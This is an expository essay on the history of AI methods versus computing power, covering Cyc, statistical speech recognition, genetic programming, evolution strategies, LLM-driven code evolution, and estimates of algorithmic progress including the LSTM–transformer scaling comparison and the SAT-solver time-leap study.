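Computing power did limit Cyc's reasoning. Its language could express almost anything that people say, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, but a general procedure for drawing conclusions from such statements is extremely slow. Lenat recalled that Cyc had tried this procedure as a last resort on more than a million queries in a row and run out of time on every one, and that this had been happening for decades. When he turned the procedure off in about 2013, the only change he noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran faster. Computers had become thousands of times faster since the 1980s, but the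 procedure was still too slow to be useful.

The team instead wrote more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning modules, such as one that balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow in a new subject, engineers asked human experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often built a new module from their answers. Slow reasoning therefore also created more work for engineers. Lenat and Marcus wrote that, with these modules, an ordinary laptop could answer an enormous number of common-sense questions almost immediately.

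Cyc had some practical uses. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, it looked for causal chains that could connect a patient's mutation to a disease. One ten-step chain led to early osteoporosis and also predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patient records. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a commercial version that searched hospital records for suitable patients. It also flagged a possible case of insider dealing because two people had once sat next to each other and so probably knew each other.

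These are respectable results for an expert system, but Lenat had hoped for far more. Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* reports that Cyc had 25 million rules by the time Lenat died on 31 August 2023. Liu, in *Cyc*, counts 30 million after forty years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The software designer Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but never managed to use it himself.

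Liu also blames the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp. Cyc never took part in public benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell how much each extra million rules added. Cyc received at least ten times the rules Lenat once thought sufficient, and much faster computers, but the learning he predicted did not follow. A defender could still say that Cyc needed more rules, but its record is strong evidence against the version of the knowledge view in which people enter the knowledge by hand.

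### Learning from text instead

While Lenat's team was writing rules, an IBM group led by Fred Jelinek was getting results in speech recognition with hardly any. *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, describes how the group trained a program on a large collection of English text. The program, which Jelinek joked got better whenever he fired a linguist, used the probability that one word follows another to guess which words a speaker had said.

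A standard puzzle of the time was how a program could correctly read both "Fruit flies like a banana" and "Time flies like an arrow". With handwritten rules, someone has to enter the fact that fruit flies exist, and the program must not treat "time flies" as insects too. A program trained on text can learn from examples that "fruit flies" is often the name of an insect.

IBM's 1984 system had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which makes 25 million possible pairs. At one every ten seconds, a person would need about 35 years of full-time work to estimate a probability for each pair. A 1-MIPS machine using 100 instructions per word could count the pairs in 100 million words of text in less than three hours.

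IBM had that much text because it had transcribed many legal documents while defending itself against antitrust cases. Few other groups had a similar collection. Learning from text therefore still relied on human labour, but people had already done that work for other purposes.

Using the model took much more computing than counting words. A mainframe took all night to transcribe one sentence. Assuming a twelve-hour night and a five-second sentence, that is nearly 9,000 times too slow for conversation. Computing power was therefore a constraint on running the model, which worked but was almost impossible to demonstrate. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced handwritten rules in research on parsing sentences, and by the end of the decade personal computers could take dictation.

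The scarce input therefore depended on the method. Teams that wrote rules by hand were short of labour, and faster machines would have helped them little, while teams that used learning from text were short of computing power and data. Lenat's choice to enter knowledge by hand was reasonable in 1984, when nobody could have built a model like the largest of 2022. By Sevilla and colleagues' figures, training one of those would have taken a 1-MIPS machine 25 billion years. But IBM's work shows that learning from text was already useful on a much smaller scale.

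Lenat's objection to learning from text was that nobody writes down the most basic facts. Lenat and Marcus point out that people don't bother to write that everyone believes cats can breathe, and they report that ChatGPT got a question about this wrong. But the chatbots of 2023 could already talk about almost any subject, and Lenat and Marcus admitted that Cyc could not. Ordinary writing evidently implies enough of what Cyc's engineers typed in for a large model to learn most of it.

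They proposed combining the two methods by having a language model draft rules for Cyc to correct. When the team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a particular date into Cyc's language, the translation looked impressive at first, but it had the date touching the object. They thought Cyc might still find it easier to correct such a draft than to translate the English from scratch. If so, more computing power could make even rule-writing easier, through the models that write the drafts.

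## Genetic programming and other evolutionary search

In genetic programming, a computer generates programs at random, changes them at random and keeps the ones that work best, whereas Cyc's engineers had to write every rule themselves. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested an evolutionary search for intelligent machines in 1948. John Holland worked out the genetic algorithm in a 1975 book, several researchers applied it to computer programs in the 1980s, and Koza became the method's leading advocate. Genetic programming can use any amount of compute, so it is a good test of what compute alone can achieve.

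### Breeding a formula

Suppose we want a formula that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 2, 6, 12 and 20. The building blocks are x, the number 1, plus, minus and times. The computer starts with a population of four random formulas and measures the fitness of each. Here fitness is the total distance between a formula's results and the right answers, so lower is better.

| Formula | Results | Total error | Chance of being the parent |
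|---|---|---|---|
| x × x | 1, 4, 9, 16 | 10 | 1/2 |
| x + x | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | 1/3 |
| x + 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 26 | 1/6 |
| x − 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 34 | 0 |

The computer selects each parent by drawing two different formulas at random and keeping the better one, which gives the chances in the last column. Crossover then replaces a random part of one parent with a random part of another. If it replaces the second x in x × x with the whole of x + 1, the child is x × (x + 1), which gets all four answers right. Mutation changes one symbol at random. Changing the times sign in x × x to a minus gives x − x, which is always zero and has an error of 40. The computer fills a second generation with such children and perhaps a copy of the best parent, measures their errors, and repeats the process until a formula is good enough or time runs out.

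Two generations of four formulas take eight program evaluations, each on four examples. Finding the answer that quickly would be lucky, because only about one crossover in 15 among these parents gives a perfect formula. Random guessing would do nearly as well, since six of the 144 formulas with two operators are right, or one in 24. But there are about two trillion formulas with ten operators, so guessing soon becomes impractical. A run with a population of 10,000 and 100 generations makes a million evaluations. If each evaluation is an electrical circuit simulation that takes a second to compute, the run takes one computer nearly twelve days.

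### Koza's five machines

Koza called a result "human-competitive" if it met one of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention or improving on a published scientific result. By 2010 he had counted 76 such results from many research groups, in fields including circuits, antennas, lenses and quantum algorithms. The standard was sometimes generous. One entry is a football-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs.

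Koza's own group produced 28 of the results between 1987 and 2002, on five successive computers.

| Machine | Period | Speed compared with the first | Human-competitive results | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | Solutions to toy problems |
| 64 Transtech processors | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | Results on one-dimensional data, unrelated to patents |
| 64 Parsytec processors | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | Many inventions patented in the 20th century |
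| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits, including the layout of their parts |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | Six inventions patented after 2000 |
| The same 1,000, in runs of about 29 days | 2002 | about 130,000 | not listed separately | Two new inventions, which then received a patent |

The two new inventions were for industrial controllers, which hold a temperature, speed or similar quantity at a chosen level. Both inventions outperformed the standard rules for setting such controllers.

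Koza concluded that each tenfold increase in computing power had brought qualitatively better results. His figures best support the claim that the later runs would have been impractical on the earlier hardware. A run that reproduced one of the post-2000 circuits took 80 hours on the Pentium cluster and would have taken the LISP machine about 127 years. The 29-day run would have taken it about 1,100 years. For six patented circuits and six patented lens systems, the program mostly found different ways to do the same job, and only one result in each group infringed the original patent.

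The trend itself is weaker evidence. The Pentium cluster was 68 times as fast as the Parsytec machine but produced the same number of results, in about half the time. Koza's ranking therefore depends on the later results being harder, and an invention isn't necessarily harder because someone patented it more recently. His group also improved its methods and chose more ambitious problems over those fifteen years. Koza claimed only a broad correlation. Running the 1990 programs on the 2002 cluster would be a cleaner test.

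Koza's best problems also resembled chess in that a computer could judge the results without human help. An engineer can state exactly what a circuit should do, and a simulator can check any design against that specification. In most of the work he listed, the simulators used more computer time than the genetic programming did.

### One score for ten thousand weights

Few fields benefited as much as circuit design, partly because most random changes harm a program that already works fairly well. For example, all four possible one-symbol mutations of the formula x × x make it worse, with errors of 20, 30, 30 and 40. Good programs are also rare. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) found in *AutoML-Zero* that only about one in ten million randomly generated learning programs could fit a straight-line relationship better than a standard method. They wrote that good programs for other trivial tasks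 can be as rare as one in 10¹².

The number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If each weight in a network must fall in the right tenth of its range, getting two weights right takes about 100 guesses, and getting ten right takes about ten billion.

Making small changes to a network that partly works takes far less computation than guessing, but it still leaves most of the available information unused. Suppose the computer slightly changes all 10,000 weights of a network and the error rises. It can't tell from the error alone which changes were responsible. Backpropagation calculates which direction to change every weight, using about three times the computation of running the network once. The computer could get the same information by trial and error if it changed one weight at a time and ran the network again after each change, which would take about 10,000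 runs.

| Network | Weights | Training time with backpropagation | Training time changing one weight at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader, 1989 | 9,760 | 3 days | 27 years |
| Largest plain digit network, 2010 | 12 million | 4.8 days | 50,000 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 60 million | 5 to 6 days | 300,000 years |

Genetic programming also suffers from bloat, where programs fill up with parts that do nothing. The formula x × x + (x − x) × (x + 1) has the same error as x × x, so selection for low error doesn't remove the extra symbols. The extra symbols may also help the formula survive, because a mutation inside the last bracket can't hurt it. Real and colleagues limited bloat by making their search delete instructions twice as often as it added them. They also made it recognise programs that behaved identically and skip retesting them, which alone made the search four times as fast.

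Finally, people choose the building blocks. Our small example would have failed without multiplication and would have taken much longer with fifty other operations to choose from.

### Evolution strategies on 1,440 cores

By 2017 researchers could try evolutionary methods with far more computing power than Koza had. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. Evolution strategies change a network's weights but not its design.

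The program adds random noise to all the weights, lets the altered network play a game and records the score. It then does the same with the opposite noise. After n games it adjusts the weights by

θ ← θ + (α/nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ).

Here θ is the list of weights, ε is the noise used in each game, F is the score, σ sets the size of the noise, and α sets the size of the step. For example, if σ is 0.1, α is 0.001, and the noise for one weight is +1 in a game that scores 12 and −1 in a game that scores 8, that weight rises by 0.001/(2 × 0.1) × (12 − 8) = 0.02. The same two scores determine how every other weight changes, including weights that had no effect on the game. The resulting errors cancel out only over many games.

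Evolution strategies trained a simulated human figure to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with 11 hours on one 18-core machine. The work divides well because all the cores can generate the same random noise, so they need to exchange only their scores. On most Atari games, the method matched A3C, a leading method that used backpropagation, but it needed 3 to 10 times as much data. With about the same amount of neural network computation, it did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

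That is a far smaller handicap than the table of training times suggests, mainly because these tasks have no exact gradient to calculate. Backpropagation can't work back through the rules of a video game, so A3C also has to estimate from random trials which actions led to a good score. Salimans and colleagues add that the number of weights can exaggerate a problem's difficulty. Giving a network two copies of every input doubles the number of weights connected to the inputs but makes the task no harder. In their experiments, larger networks did slightly better than smaller ones.

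The random changes still had to be useful. In some Atari games, the altered networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, so the program could learn little from their scores. The team solved this by changing how the networks scaled their internal numbers.

### Rediscovering backpropagation

AutoML-Zero, the Google project that measured how rare good learning programs are, tried to evolve whole learning methods. Each candidate program had one part that set up its variables, one that made predictions and one that learned from the right answers. The team provided 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school and deliberately left out derivatives, which backpropagation relies on.

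In one experiment, the search rediscovered backpropagation in a program that trained a two-layer network. But the team had helped the search a great deal by generating the training data with networks of exactly that kind, allowing only the operations such a network needs, and fixing the number of instructions in each part of the program.

A more open search allowed 58 operations for predicting and learning, and ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. The best program distinguished two kinds of small picture with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for an ordinary two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear method. The comparison was fair because the team tuned the two standard methods with as much compute as it had spent on the evolved one. The program contained several useful techniques, such as adding up the weights from every training step, but researchers already knew similar ones.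 The search could not have produced convolutional networks because the available operations couldn't express them.

The search's five days, or 137 years of processor time, would be enough to test between 9 and 43 trillion programs at the project's stated speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core. If a 2019 core was 1,000 times as fast as the 1-MIPS machines that AI researchers had in 1990, one of those machines would have needed 137,000 years for the same search. People had found backpropagation decades before this search, using calculus and very little computing.

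Real and colleagues also tested which parts of their search mattered, using 1,000 cores and a simpler set of operations. In its basic form, none of 30 runs produced a program that beat a plain neural network. Skipping duplicate programs raised the number of successful runs to 4, adding handwritten digits to the training tasks raised it to 8, and stopping poor programs early raised it to 16. Skipping duplicates and stopping early both let the same cores test more programs, so more evaluations helped in this system. Crossover did not help in early trials.

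### Language models that propose the changes

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that replaces random mutation with a language model. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores each new version. The model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, and the system uses the evaluator's scores to select which new versions to keep (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) used a fast model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ideas. AlphaEvolve has improved several mathematical bounds, and Google has deployed some of its algorithms in the company's computing infrastructure.

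Systems of this kind need few evaluations. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four similar systems. AutoML-Zero tested 100 programs on one core in a twentieth of a second or less. The tasks were different, but the gap is so large that better proposals must explain most of it. A language model rarely generates something like x − x, because it was trained on many human-written programs.

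Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, removed the evolutionary part to find out how much it still contributes. They asked a language model for many separate programs and kept the best one. With a budget of $20 per problem, this matched or beat an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. A second simple method, which showed the model randomly selected earlier programs that had run successfully, matched or beat it on six. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each of these problems, so the exact counts could easily change. On ten programming problems, both simple methods won eight times.

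How people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of 26 circles in a square in all three runs when its instructions included expert hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, AlphaEvolve and the three methods in the comparison had all lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and the three methods reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large. People did this setup work, just as they had chosen the building blocks in earlier systems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

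Pelleriti and colleagues found that much of the later search only adjusted numbers. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned the constants with a standard method, using 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the whole run. About 30% of the lines the language models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, so some of the search is still wasted even though the models propose better changes.

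Other evidence suggests that evolution helps. In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaEvolve did significantly worse without either its evolutionary loop or its stronger language models. In the 11-dimensional kissing problem, where the goal is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while none of the methods in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison got beyond 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so the gap doesn't show how much evolution contributed.

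More evaluations can partly make up for a weaker source of candidate programs. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system, tested different language models on packing circles into a square. Three strong models beat AlphaEvolve's reported result within the normal budget. A small model with 20 billion weights fell short within that budget but beat AlphaEvolve's result after 50 more rounds.

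These systems have mostly moved the compute from testing programs to training the model that writes them. If each of AutoML-Zero's cores did ten billion operations a second, its five-day search took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training one of the largest models of 2022 took nearly 20,000 times as many. Backpropagation, which evolutionary search once competed with, made that training possible, so evolutionary search now depends heavily on it.

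### What a better method was worth in hardware

Genetic programming and neural networks are both general methods that improve with more computation. Sutton's "bitter lesson" doesn't cover how quickly each method improves, so it would not have helped a funder in 1990 choose between them.

Koza's 29-day run on the Pentium cluster used about 9 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles, and training AlexNet took 5.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. At 10% to 35% of its maximum speed, the cluster could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in 50 to 175 days, ignoring the time to move data between processors. So in 2002 a single research group already had roughly enough raw computing power to train AlexNet. The group used it to design controllers, which was a reasonable use of the machine and led to a patent. But evolving AlexNet's 60 million weights on the same cluster would have been hopeless.

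Training by changing one weight at a time takes about 3,300 times as much computation as backpropagation for the 1989 digit reader, and about 20 million times as much for AlexNet. If computing power doubles every 21 months, closing the first gap takes about 20 years and closing the second about 42. Compute was probably the binding constraint on Koza's circuit designs, because his method already worked and faster machines let him tackle harder problems. Anyone trying to evolve a large image-recognition network would have gained more from learning about backpropagation than from any computer they could buy.

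## How much better methods depend on more computing power

Backpropagation saves far more computation in a network the size of AlexNet than in the 1989 digit reader, because its advantage over changing one weight at a time grows with the number of weights. If other inventions also help more in larger networks, today's methods might have made little difference on the computers of 1970 or 1990, even if researchers had known them all.

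### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure the value of a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed result:

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs.

If an old method needs 10¹⁵ operations to reach a 10% error rate and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁴, the gain is fivefold. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold figure for image recognition measures this kind of gain.

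A single number can describe the gain from a better method only if the gain is the same at every level of compute. Suppose the old method needs 10¹⁸ operations to get the error down to 5%, and the new one needs 10¹⁶. The gain is 100 at that error level, but it may differ at others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one gets the same result with C/f(C). The paper calls a method scale-dependent if f(C) changes with C.

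### The 22,000-fold estimate

A language model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the piece that actually comes next. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula of this form:

L = A/(pN)^α + B/(qD)^β.

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the amount of training text. The factors p and q stand for the quality of the methods, and in the formula each grows by a fixed percentage every year. According to the fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

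At that rate, methods would have become about 22,000 times as efficient from 2014 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues give the same figure for 2012 to 2023. Actual computing power grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, so Ho and colleagues concluded that it had contributed more than better methods had. They called their extrapolation naive because they had not seen a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also warned that recent innovations might do little for much smaller models.

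Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also criticized the formula for assuming that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. Suppose that one laboratory has a good method and trains a model on a billion words, while another has a poor method, trains on ten billion and gets the same result. Someone who can't see the difference in methods will conclude that ten times as much text doesn't improve results. Since datasets also grew over the years, anyone using the formula will then mistake improvements from more text for improvements from better methods.

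Controlled experiments put the exponent β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Whitfill's first guess was that Ho and colleagues had overstated yearly progress about ninefold. If that held for the whole estimate, compute requirements would have halved every six years, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. The bias can also make progress look too slow, because laboratories with the best methods may also have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, the estimate could be 16.5% or 93% a year when true progress was 45%.

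In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", though he still thought efficiency was improving several-fold a year. The 22,000-fold figure is best treated as a rough guess with very wide error bars.

### Testing the changes one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 1 in 200.

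| Newer component | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each block of layers | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, with a separate step size for each weight | One step size for all weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each word's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

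Multiplying such gains together exaggerates the total. When the team put four older components back at once, the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold, or 2.7-fold by another measure. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T.

The team also compared the modern transformer with the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997 that reads text in order. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold. From other studies they took rough gains of 2-fold for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their weights for each word, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying all four gains gives about 76. A decade of progress therefore came to less than 100-fold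 for small models, which left the remaining factor of 290 unaccounted for.

### Two power laws

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million weights. For each type, the best loss at a given amount of compute C closely followed a power law:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Even the best possible predictor would have a loss of 1.9, because what a person writes next is never fully predictable. Ten times the compute cuts the loss above 1.9 by 19% for the transformer but only 14% for the LSTM.

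If we set the two losses equal, the gain from using the transformer is about C^0.388/106,000, where C is the transformer's compute. Every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about six. If the exponents were the same, C would cancel out and the gain would be the same at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues report that the gain grew from 7.9 to 29 within their experiments. Extrapolated to the compute of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the gain is about 77. The formula gives slightly different values because the published exponents are rounded, but it is accurate enough to estimate how much the transformer would have helped on older machines.

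| Compute | Roughly equal to | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ operations | Four months on a 1-MIPS machine | 1 |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | The largest training runs in Sevilla and colleagues' series up to 2010 | 3 |
| 3 × 10¹⁵ | A year on a 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997 | 10 |
| 5 × 10¹⁷ | Training AlexNet in 2012 | 70 |

The table assumes one useful operation per instruction, and its last row is beyond the range of the LSTM experiments. By this estimate, the transformer would have had no advantage on the 1-MIPS machines that most AI researchers used until 1990. If the lines continue that far down, the LSTM would have been the better choice below 10¹³ operations.

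At the scale of the largest training runs of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer gives an extrapolated gain of a factor of 352. A change in how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more training text gives a further factor of 3.7. The rule from 2020 favoured networks that were too big for their data, and the resulting loss in efficiency grew with scale. All the other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate.

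If this is right, most of the apparent improvement in methods came from using two ideas at ever larger scales. The measured rate of progress also depends heavily on the baseline model. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, the same series of mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

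The figure of 3,360 is much less certain than the measurements behind it. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the largest models. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave 6,930, about twice the current figure.

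The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Developers spent years learning how to train large transformers, and almost nobody did the same for LSTMs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a modernised LSTM reached a lower training loss than transformers with the same compute. Processing text in order is therefore not a handicap in itself, and some of the transformer's lead may come from the work researchers put into training it.

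Other choices in the experiment favoured the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained it on a large collection of web pages, using the AdamW optimizer and a modern method of splitting text into tokens. A team in 2012 would have had none of these. They also used passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that longer passages may suit transformers better.

The experiments covered only language and tested no method from before 2012, so they can't show how much earlier inventions depended on scale. Their findings may not extend to image recognition, where dropout and training on shifted images greatly improved even Karpathy's tiny digit network.

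### What studies from 2026 add

Researchers disagree about whether changing a network's design can alter the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of today's language models fix the exponents, and that design and data affect only the coefficients. Their formula fits three families of models well, but all three consist of transformers, so the fit is little evidence about LSTMs. Their argument is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that a 2017-style transformer and a modern one have nearly the same exponent, 0.089 and 0.093.

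Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found that adding layers to a transformer partway through training did alter the exponent. The gain rose from 1.55 at 10²⁰ operations to 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹. They tested their forecast by training a model with eight times the compute of any run used to fit the curve, and its loss matched the forecast. The effect is small so far, but it is better supported than the long LSTM extrapolation.

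The gain from mixture-of-experts networks may also depend more on scale than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain grew with compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured progress differently. They trained combinations of model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them mostly on multiple-choice questions. Better designs gave a gain of 3.7 and better data a gain of 12, but the combined gain was only about 15, so these gains overlapped too. Patel and Han think new designs helped mainly by making it possible to train at very large scale without the training breaking down, a benefit that small-scale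 tests can't measure.

The gain from data would have been hard to obtain earlier, because most of the newer collections are filtered from huge copies of the web, which did not exist in 1985.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold while shared technical improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold. It also found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, the kind of variation that worried Whitfill. But technical progress had its largest effects on models below the frontier, which seems to contradict the idea that big models gain most.

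One explanation could be distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. But somebody had to train the larger model first, so although a method like this makes small computers more useful today, it would not have helped when every computer was small.

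### New software on a 1999 computer

A SAT solver might be given the conditions "A or B", "not A, or C" and "not B, or not C", which all hold if A and C are true and B is false. Each extra variable doubles the number of possible combinations of true and false values. When a modern solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination of choices. The solver needs no training examples, so a small computer is not held back by how much data it can process.

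Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers dating from 1996–2003 and three dating from 2016–2019 on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems, so each group of three could solve at most 600 in total on each computer.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers | 158 | 240 |
| Three new solvers | 281 | 573 |

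New software on the old computer beat old software on the new one, by 281 to 240. The lead is small, and it disappears if we count how many problems at least one solver in a team could solve, which was 124 for both teams. Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems or solvers could give a different result. They also left out three other old solvers, Relsat, Satz and SATO, each of which solved fewer than 20 problems on the 2019 computer.

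Here too, better software gained more from faster hardware. The faster computer added 82 solutions for the old solvers and 292 for the new ones. MapleSat19, which won a solver competition in 2019, solved 77 problems on the 1999 computer, only four more than a solver from 1996. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern machines. Stockfish's lead over older chess engines similarly shrank on slow computers. Still, someone with a 1999 computer would have gained at least as much from twenty years of better solvers as from twenty years of better hardware.

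### Which of the three views does this support?

The language results, unlike the SAT results, fit the view that computers were too slow, since the biggest improvement in method would not have helped at 10¹³ operations.

McCarthy's view, by contrast, fits logical reasoning, his own field, where better ideas did make old computers much more capable. It would hold for learning from text only if some other technique worked well on a small machine, and nobody has found one. That may be partly because few people have looked. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. If compute had stayed at its 1990 level, they might have found better methods for small machines.

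Scale-dependence supports the search view more than any other. A researcher with a 1-MIPS computer could have spent four months testing a transformer against an LSTM, seen no difference and reasonably dropped the idea. Forethought argues that with plentiful compute, by contrast, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. More compute therefore makes good ideas easier to recognise as well as quicker to test.

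But this explains only part of the delay. At 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer's gain is already at least sixfold, which is large enough to notice easily. The $151,000 cluster used in 2000 to train a system to read Japanese characters could have done that much arithmetic in under two hours, or about 5,000 such runs in a year. Slow computers therefore explain little of the seventeen years between then and the transformer's publication in 2017.
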